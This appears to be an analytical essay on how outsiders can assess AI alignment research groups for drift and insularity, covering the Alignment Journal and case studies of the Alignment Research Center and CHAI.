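At least four of the Alignment Journal's eight senior editors hold university posts. They include Andrew Saxe of University College London, who studies the theory of deep learning and its uses in neuroscience, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, a co-author of "The Off-Switch Game". Another editor is Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate. Open Philanthropy's reviewers disagreed about her draft on optimal predictors in 2016. The advisory board includes Christiano, one of the four advisers in that review, and Jacob Tsimerman, a Toronto mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and also works on OpenAI's safety team.

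The board is therefore much broader than any single nonprofit. Several members built their reputations in fields where alignment researchers have no influence, and they could recognize a rediscovered theorem in learning theory or game theory. But most of them already work on alignment, so they are less likely than complete outsiders to question whether the field's central problems are the right ones. The editors also need some insiders, because a board without any would struggle to judge the value of the work.

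Most of the Alignment Journal's money comes from funders closer to the field. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools donations from several people, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave more, and NTT Research, a company laboratory, provided in-kind support. The journal's parent organization, Principles of Intelligence, also runs ILIAD and a research fellowship, so the journal is likely to receive papers from people in those projects. Donors do not choose the papers, and having several donors makes the journal less dependent on any one donor's opinion. The founders hope to make the journal an independent nonprofit.

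Some of the Alignment Journal's editorial rules could bring in outsiders. Under its published plans, editors would usually invite at most one reviewer suggested by an author, and any researcher could volunteer to review a paper listed on the website. Volunteers will probably already follow alignment research, so editors will still have to recruit others. The journal also plans to use language models to find qualified reviewers whom editors might not know through colleagues or citations. If editors invite those people and act on their criticisms, the journal could be much less insular than its list of donors suggests.

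### What machines can check

Reviewers are expensive partly because checking a proof takes a long time, and computers can now do much of that work. The author, or an AI model the author uses, writes the proof in a formal language, as Fallenstein and Kumar did in their paper on reflection. A small program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Readers have to trust this program instead of the author or the AI model, and they still have to make sure that the formal definitions and theorem match the paper's description of them.

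That last task still needs care. One of the first papers under review at the Alignment Journal illustrates what a human reviewer would still have to do. In the paper's model, an AI agent proposes actions, and each member of a panel of AI reviewers reports whether a proposal would serve that reviewer's own interests. The paper proves exactly when a voting rule protects the person the AIs work for, even if no reviewer shares that person's goals.

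Suppose a person values speed and safety equally, one AI reviewer cares only about speed, and another cares only about safety. If an action has to satisfy both reviewers, it cannot leave the person worse off overall. If an action can pass despite one objection, the speed reviewer alone can approve one that adds 10 units of speed and removes 20 of safety, which leaves the person 10 units worse off. To prevent such losses in general, the reviewers' interests must still add up to the person's own, with suitable weights, after removing as many reviewers as the rule allows to object. The sum may also include an extra term that no available action can make negative.

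A proof checker could confirm the theorem, but not the assumptions that real AI reviewers have stable interests of this kind, that they report them honestly, and that anyone could find out what those interests are. The paper's experiments with existing models help test these assumptions for current systems. A referee would still have to judge whether the assumptions are likely to hold for much more capable ones.

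AI reviewers can help with the parts of a paper that nobody has formalized. The Alignment Journal's survey of such tools describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where each of 22,977 submissions received an AI review alongside the human ones. Each AI review cost less than $1 and took less than a day. Across 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews higher than human reviews on six of nine measures, with one of the largest gaps in finding technical errors. But 49% of reviewers said the AI had missed things that people would catch, and only 14% said it had changed their evaluation. Its typical faults included nitpicking and poor judgment of novelty and significance.

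Those models are already out of date, and AI reviewers will probably get much better at judging novelty, because they can search the literature for earlier versions of a result. Their judgments of relevance are harder to improve because nobody has a set of known answers to test them against. In a small comparison by the Unjournal, which commissions public reviews, the strongest models' overall ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings agreed with each other. An AI reviewer that matched human experts this well could still have taken either side in the dispute about MIRI.

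AI may still make arguments about relevance easier to follow. The Alignment Journal is watching a proposal by Allen-Zhu and Xu in which authors and reviewers would try to convince an AI arbitrator instead of each other. Allen-Zhu and Xu argue that judging arguments from both sides is easier than writing a review from scratch. An arbitrator could detect that an author had never answered an objection, even if it could not tell whether future AI systems would satisfy the author's assumptions.

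Making work easier to check could also make drift worse. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues measured success with public benchmarks. They chose problems that could be measured this way partly because an automated researcher's errors could go unnoticed on tasks that people find hard to judge.

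If AI speeds up research more when a benchmark or proof checker can assess it, the gap in output between that research and other work will grow. In the invented example of a field that hires by paper count, if a nearby problem yielded ten papers for every one on the central problem, only 9% of researchers would be working on the central problem after one round. Committees could resist this by giving less weight to the number of correct results. Funders and journals could also use the money they save on checking proofs to pay reviewers to examine whether a result's assumptions are likely to hold.

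## How an outsider can tell which failure has occurred

A funder, student or official who cannot judge a group's mathematics can still use nine checks to look for evidence of drift and insularity. Most need only public documents and a few conversations, though checking proofs and translating technical claims may also take some money or a language model.

### Checks for drift

An outsider can check for drift by comparing a group's recent papers with the problem it set out to solve. The oldest dated statement of that problem is the best one to use, because groups rewrite their mission pages. Theorems are more informative than introductions, which are the easiest part of a paper to reword. Making the same comparison for papers from an earlier year shows whether anything has changed. This can show that a group now mentions its original problem only in opening paragraphs. But preparatory work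 can look like drift, and a group with a very broad agenda will never seem to leave it.

An outsider can then list the assumptions each paper added and ask whether they would hold in the situation people are worried about. A language model can draft the list for the authors to correct. The off-switch game, for example, leaves out mistakes by the robot's designers. Every theorem needs assumptions, so a long list doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. It is a worse sign if an assumption removes the danger and nobody has tried to weaken that assumption five years later.

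An outsider can also ask researchers what they would do differently if their result were false. Those working on a real obstacle can usually name a plan they would drop or a design they would stop trusting, while those who have drifted may be able to name only the later papers that depend on the result. A minor lemma may matter only through a long chain of later work, but its authors should be able to describe that chain. Articulate researchers will answer well whether or not they have drifted, so it helps to ask two members of the group separately and keep their answers to compare with what they do when a result fails.

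### Checks for insularity

Someone from a neighboring field can try to restate the group's main claim without its private terms, and the group can say whether the restatement is right. If nothing is lost, the jargon was only a convenience, but if the claim turns out to be trivial or already known, the jargon made that hard to see. A restatement can also leave out part of a new idea, so the group should have a chance to define what is missing.

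The restated claim makes earlier work easier to find, because a search for a private term will miss work that uses the standard one. University researchers also rediscover existing ideas. *The Off-Switch Game*, for example, belongs to a family of models called assistance games, in which an AI helps a person whose goal it does not know. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Fern and colleagues had independently introduced the same kind of model, which they formalized in 2014 as a decision problem with a hidden goal. They also proved that the best action can be extremely hard to compute, even when every action has a predictable effect. Work found in a search may be similar without being the same, so someone has to compare the theorems.

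An outsider can use a proof checker or hire a referee to look for errors, but finding none in a few proofs is weak evidence that a group is careful. A group that gets one proof in ten wrong has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting ten in a row right.

Another check is whether outsiders use the group's results. A user counts as an outsider if they have a different employer, supervisor and main funder from the group. Their own argument should also depend on the result, so citing it is not enough. This check is less informative for new results, which people have had little time to use. If outsiders use a theorem for something unrelated to alignment, that is evidence against insularity but not against drift.

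An outsider can see how the group treats critics by reading its reply to the most competent published objection. In a good reply, the group states the objection in a form the critic would accept, then concedes it or identifies the step in dispute. If the group only explains why such a person was bound to disagree, that suggests an echo chamber. The lack of a reply is ambiguous, because a small group cannot answer every critic.

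Finally, an outsider can check whether the group announces its failures, starting with old predictions that had dates and with definitions and projects the group no longer mentions. A group that takes risks should have some failures to report. But small failures are easy to admit, and outsiders cannot learn much from an announcement that lacks technical details, as MIRI's did in 2020.

| Sign | Neither | Drift only | Insularity only | Both |
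|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the original problem | Authors can explain it | Only in introductions | Explained, but only insiders find it convincing | Nobody explains it or asks |
| Assumptions that remove the danger | Later papers weaken them | They stay | Members share them without stating them | They stay, unstated |
| Main claim in standard terms | Little is lost | Little is lost | It changes or becomes trivial | It changes, and is off the problem |
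| Earlier work | Cited | Cited | Outsiders point it out | Outsiders point it out |
| Users | Outsiders working on alignment | Outsiders working on other things | Mostly members | Mostly members, for other purposes |
| Critics | Answered | Answered on proofs, not on relevance | Discounted | Discounted |
| Failures | Announced with details | Failed proofs announced, the lost problem not | Known only inside | Not announced |

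Real groups will rarely fit one column exactly. The first two rows are the most useful for detecting drift, and the others for detecting insularity.

### What can look like failure

Slow but sound work may produce few papers and no outside users for years. Unlike a stalled project, it usually leaves by-products such as partial results, a sharper statement of the problem, or a list of approaches that do not work. According to MIRI, logical induction grew out of two papers whose approach reviewers had thought unpromising. Outsiders can guard against confusing slow work with stalled work by asking the group to set a dated milestone and say what missing it would mean.

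Some early ideas are hard to express in anyone's terms. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a visitor who thought that eliciting latent knowledge made sense as philosophy but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models. By the time of the visit, the center had moved to a framework that it could test on small networks. The earlier vocabulary looked private partly because nobody could yet state the idea precisely. Insularity is a more likely explanation if the same words are still undefined years later and newcomers have to learn them by imitation.

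People can also mistake outside hostility for refutation. A critic gives evidence against a result by identifying a false step, a missing definition or an earlier proof. Schwarz did this in his review of functional decision theory, while the academics who regarded alignment as a fringe subject did not. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a sound objection because the critic was rude. An outsider can avoid both mistakes by restating the objection in one neutral sentence and asking the group to answer it.

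### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, without waiting to see it happen, and then train the system until the estimate is acceptably low. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, in which one researcher gives a personal account of the agenda, lists five ingredients:

1. Estimators that predict a network's behavior from its internal computations instead of from samples of its outputs.
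2. Tools that find structure as training creates it and turn it into advice for the estimators.
3. A way to handle real-world data.
4. A mathematical definition of the behavior to train toward.
5. Optionally, a way to tell when an output looks good for the wrong reasons.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows why knowing the structure of a problem could help in estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If we know the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. But if the three conditions in fact always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

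The sample for this assessment is ten public pieces since 2024 whose subject is clear from an abstract, summary or opening. Four of them mainly describe or discuss the agenda: the personal account, Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, Christiano's *Returning to ARC*, and a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher, on obstacles to the plan. Their fit with the agenda is no evidence that ARC is following it, so only the other six count:

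- *Competing with sampling*, which states ARC's central conjecture and reports early results.
- A post on estimating averages of random products, which the Alignment Research Center lists among its latest work.
- *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), a paper on simple neural networks.
- A contest, run with the company AIcrowd, to improve on ARC's estimates for such networks.
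- *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), on the rules that a good estimator should obey.
- *Low probability estimation*, a talk about predicting rare outputs.

A piece counts as addressing the agenda if it works toward one of the five ingredients. All six do, but two are doubtful because the contest is not a theoretical result and the 2024 paper came before the current agenda. A strict count is four out of six.

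All six are about estimators, the ingredient on which ARC has made the most progress. According to the personal account, ARC has spent very little time on real data, and the definition of good behavior is the most neglected part of the plan. Nobody has turned the fifth ingredient into a precise conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold. ARC has not drifted by the definition used here, because it says openly what it has set aside and can still explain how the estimators would help, although a skeptic could say that tractable mathematics is taking attention away from the rest of the problem.

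Older documents make the Alignment Research Center (ARC) look worse in this comparison. In late 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* set out a three-step plan: define what an explanation is, find explanations for a model's important behaviors, and check whether a particular output occurred because of a given explanation. The post predicted significant progress on the definition and the check within six months. The check is essentially the fifth ingredient, which still hasn't been stated precisely. On the definition, *Research update towards a law of iterated expectations* reported that researchers had tried to formalize one principle for good estimates, run into obstacles even in simple cases, and rejected their formalization. The prediction was far too optimistic, but outsiders know this because ARC published both the prediction and the setbacks.

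The main result on neural networks shows how an outsider can check whether a theorem's assumptions exclude the danger being studied. The method starts with the distribution of a network's inputs and calculates statistics for each layer from those of the layer before, without running a large number of inputs through the network. The theorem concerns average accuracy over networks with random weights, as the layers become infinitely wide, and it assumes that the inputs follow a bell curve. A network with random weights has learned nothing and cannot deceive anyone, so these assumptions exclude the danger. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats the result as a first step, and its relevance depends on tools for finding structure in trained networks. ARC's account describes ideas about those tools as half-baked and notes that researchers do not fully understand a single nontrivial example.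 It says that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag". An outsider can ask every six months whether researchers have found any, without following the proofs.

The Alignment Research Center's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is harder to put in plain terms. It says that for any type of network, some algorithm given a short explanation of the network's structure can estimate its average output about as accurately as random sampling, in about the same time, and can do so "mechanistically". Without the last word the claim is trivial, because random sampling itself would satisfy it. The center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its researchers have strong enough opinions about what it means to use it as a guide. Roughly, a mechanistic method never assumes that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. If a network outputs 1 on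 a hundred test inputs, a sampler will guess that it always does, while a mechanistic estimator needs a reason based on the network's structure before concluding that.

This reliance on shared judgment is a limited sign of insularity. Any competent mathematician can understand the result about random networks without the undefined word, because the claim is that one algorithm is more efficient than another. On LessWrong, a commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* restated the broader idea as a generalization of statistical independence and connected it to research on causality. Other restatements have been less successful. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, a summary for outsiders, suggests that success would lead to alignment methods people can read, but ARC expects that its explanations may be as incomprehensible to people as the networks themselves.

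Restating the conjecture can also show what it would mean for safety. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* uses the example of a combination lock that almost never opens. If an event has probability *p*, always guessing zero gives a squared error of *p*², while averaging *N* samples gives an expected squared error of about *p*/*N*. If *p* is one in a million, guessing zero is therefore more accurate than sampling until *N* passes a million. An estimator could match sampling on smaller budgets without providing any information about a rare catastrophe, so a funder should ask how ARC's methods perform on larger budgets.

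If the theorem about random networks were false, ARC would lose its best example but could look for another. The plan would be in much more trouble if some behavior had no explanation. Christiano thinks all computational phenomena very likely have good explanations, partly because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprise they studied. The plan also depends on finding the explanations being not much harder than training the network, and he gives that less than even odds. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) questions whether mathematicians' experience is good evidence that explanations always exist. Mathematicians who expect every coincidence to have a reason may avoid the areas where that is false, so their experience would seem to confirm the expectation either way.

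Outsiders have discussed ARC's ideas, but in the works considered here, no one outside its circle clearly relies on any of the six pieces. The contest could change that, because outsiders will be able to show that they have beaten ARC's algorithm without having to persuade anyone at ARC. ARC also publicized Matolcsi's posts about obstacles to its plan. Overall, ARC shows little sign of drift and some risk of insularity, mainly because it publishes much of its work itself and a central term depends on its researchers' judgment.

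### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at Berkeley with affiliates at other universities. CHAI (2020) described its purpose as understanding and solving the problem of control in AI. According to its research page, much of its work has been on systems that are uncertain about their objectives and therefore defer to people. The page also lists many other interests, including interpretability and "various AI capabilities". Almost any AI paper would fit that list, so it is fairer to compare its papers with the narrower statement.

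Choosing a sample is harder for a university group. The publication list on CHAI's website covers affiliates' work on many subjects, including a review of ways to diagnose COVID-19. The sample here comes instead from the January 2026 version of dblp's *Stuart Russell 0001*, which lists papers by CHAI's director. It leaves out work that CHAI researchers did without Russell and everything from 2026. It also includes research that Russell may never have considered part of CHAI's agenda.

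Nine of the 2025 works have titles that refer to a formal model, a guarantee or a theoretical account. The tenth, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), is a doubtful case because it mainly presents a method for solving assistance games, tested in Minecraft. A paper meets the strict definition if it is about assistance games, and the broad one if it is about systems that seek human help or stay close to behavior people trust. The venues in the table are peer-reviewed AI conferences.

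| Subject | On the agenda? | Listed venue |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game with private information | Strictly | AAAI |
| Interference with observations in assistance games | Strictly | ICML |
| Solving large assistance games | Strictly, but doubtful as theory | ICML |
| Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help | Broadly | ICML |
| Asking for help while still earning high reward | Broadly | Preprint |
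| Keeping a learner close to trusted behavior | Broadly | UAI |
| Intrinsic motivation and reward shaping | No | ICLR |
| Moving from simulation to the real world | No | Preprint |
| Reasoning in continuous chains of thought | No | Preprint |
| How training produces such reasoning | No | Preprint |

The count is three out of ten under the strict rule and six under the broad one. Other choices would change it, such as counting two papers on how language models reason as theory. Both would be off the agenda, though someone could argue that they matter for oversight because a continuous chain of thought replaces written reasoning with numbers that people cannot read.

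Drift requires a change, so seven papers off the strict agenda are not enough to show it. dblp lists nine conference papers by Russell for 2021 and nine for 2025. Judging by their titles, three in each year are about learning people's preferences or assistance games. The 2021 list also includes papers on causal trees and learning from recorded data. Russell seems to have worked on several subjects throughout, which is normal for a professor and is not evidence that one subject replaced another.

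These papers also don't support the claim that referees reject work on the central problems. Five of the six papers that fit the broad agenda have a conference venue, compared with one of the other four. Timing probably explains much of that difference, because the three off-agenda preprints date from May 2025 or later and may have been accepted since.

The papers about asking for help show what to look for in the assumptions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees rely on trying everything, which is dangerous when some mistakes are irreparable. In their model, an agent makes a series of decisions and tries to maximize the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe on each one. An agent with a 99.9% chance of safety on each decision has only a 37% chance of getting through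 1,000 decisions, but raising the chance on each decision to 99.999% gives it a 99% chance of getting through them all.

The agent can ask a mentor for help a limited number of times, and it aims to do nearly as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues also assume that an action the mentor calls safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. These assumptions still allow the agent to blunder in an unfamiliar situation, so the theorem is relevant to that danger. They rule out the danger in the shutdown problem, because the designers decide when the agent asks for help and the agent has no reason of its own to avoid the mentor. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent with a poor mentor could meet it and still perform poorly.

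Plaut can explain why the result matters. In *Generalization and caution agenda*, Plaut argues that many safety failures happen when a system meets unfamiliar situations, and that no reward function can settle the right behavior for all of them in advance. Systems therefore need to notice when they are uncertain and act cautiously, for example by asking for help. Without a safety guarantee for asking for help, designers would need some other safe fallback. In *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) prove that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in this setting also earns high reward. CHAI researchers have also tested asking for help in experiments. According to CHAI's summary of one study, it mostly worked, but the methods still had substantial weaknesses.

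Plaut's career also doesn't fit the usual account of selection. According to his website, he wrote a dissertation on dividing resources fairly and then worked at the ride-hailing company Lyft before moving to AI safety. He wants methods that researchers can test on today's systems but that could scale to very advanced AI. That preference could pull research toward near-term problems or help researchers catch mistakes early.

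Assistance games pass the translation check easily, since they use standard ideas from game theory. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recasts the game as a signaling game, a model economists already use, in which one player knows something and sends a message to another. The translation makes it easier to see the assumption that the human and the robot both know the range of preferences the human might have and how likely each is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* likewise follows earlier work in assuming that both players know the robot's initial beliefs. Someone using a real AI system usually has no idea what it initially believes about her, so CHAI's theorists should be able to say what happens when the two players start with different beliefs.

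Several research groups have built on CHAI's framework or defined their work against it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) places assistance games within a broader theory that also covers what an agent may observe and when it may interrupt. *The Oversight Game* asks when people should use their limited capacity for oversight, rather than what they want. It credits *AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw and colleagues, with the first scalable way to solve assistance games, but does not depend on that method. These groups mostly use ideas from 2016, and *AssistanceZero* is the only one of the ten recent papers with a clear outside citation here. An assessor would also need to check whether any of these researchers had trained at CHAI or shared a main funder with CHAI, which names Open Philanthropy among its sponsors.

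The most fundamental criticism is that people may not have the kind of preferences these models need. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that being uncertain about which utility function a person has is different from being uncertain whether she has one at all. If some values cannot be compared, the function the AI is trying to learn does not exist. Papers Russell co-wrote in 2024, on preferences that change and on combining feedback from people who disagree, weaken the assumption of one fixed set of preferences. But the paper on changing preferences still represents them as reward functions, so it does not fully answer the objection. CHAI's response to this criticism would be a good test of whether its researchers engage with questions about the relevance of their models as well as about their proofs.

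The evidence for insularity at CHAI is weak, because referees and outside theorists regularly read its work. The evidence for drift is weak too. Many of Russell's papers are on other subjects, but that was also true in 2021, and CHAI's researchers are still relaxing the assumptions of their original models.

### Costs and the size of the sample

| Measure | ARC | CHAI |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces sampled | 10 | 10 |
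| New research | 6 | 10 |
| On the agenda, strict rule | 4 | 3 |
| On the agenda, broad rule | 6 | 6 |
| Peer reviewed | At most 3 | At least 6 |
| Clear outside citation or use | None confirmed | 1 |

Both figures for outside use are minimums that a full citation search would probably raise. ARC's review count is a maximum. Three of its six research pieces, a contest and two blog posts, had no referees, and an outsider would have to check which of the other three a journal or conference has accepted. The two agenda counts are not directly comparable, because ARC publishes its one program on its own website, while Russell's list covers a professor's whole output.

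Five of ARC's pieces and four of CHAI's may need the missing reviews. Nine reviews would cost about $7,650 at the $850 per paper that the ODYSSEY conference spent, or $27,000 at the Alignment Journal's planned $3,000. Judging relevance takes longer. Daniel Dewey spent 100 hours on MIRI's program, and paying a specialist to spend the same time on each of these two would add $20,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. The total is small compared with a grant of several million dollars but far too much for a student, who could start with the free checks and ask each group for any reviews it already has.

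Ten papers are too few to prove much. If CHAI's ten papers were a random sample, finding six on the broad agenda would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 31% to 83%. They are not a random sample, and two reasonable people could sort several of them differently. Finding three relevant papers out of nine in both 2021 and 2025 therefore rules out only a dramatic change. A funder would learn more by repeating the count every year with the same sorting rule and having the papers sorted by someone who does not know their authors or dates.
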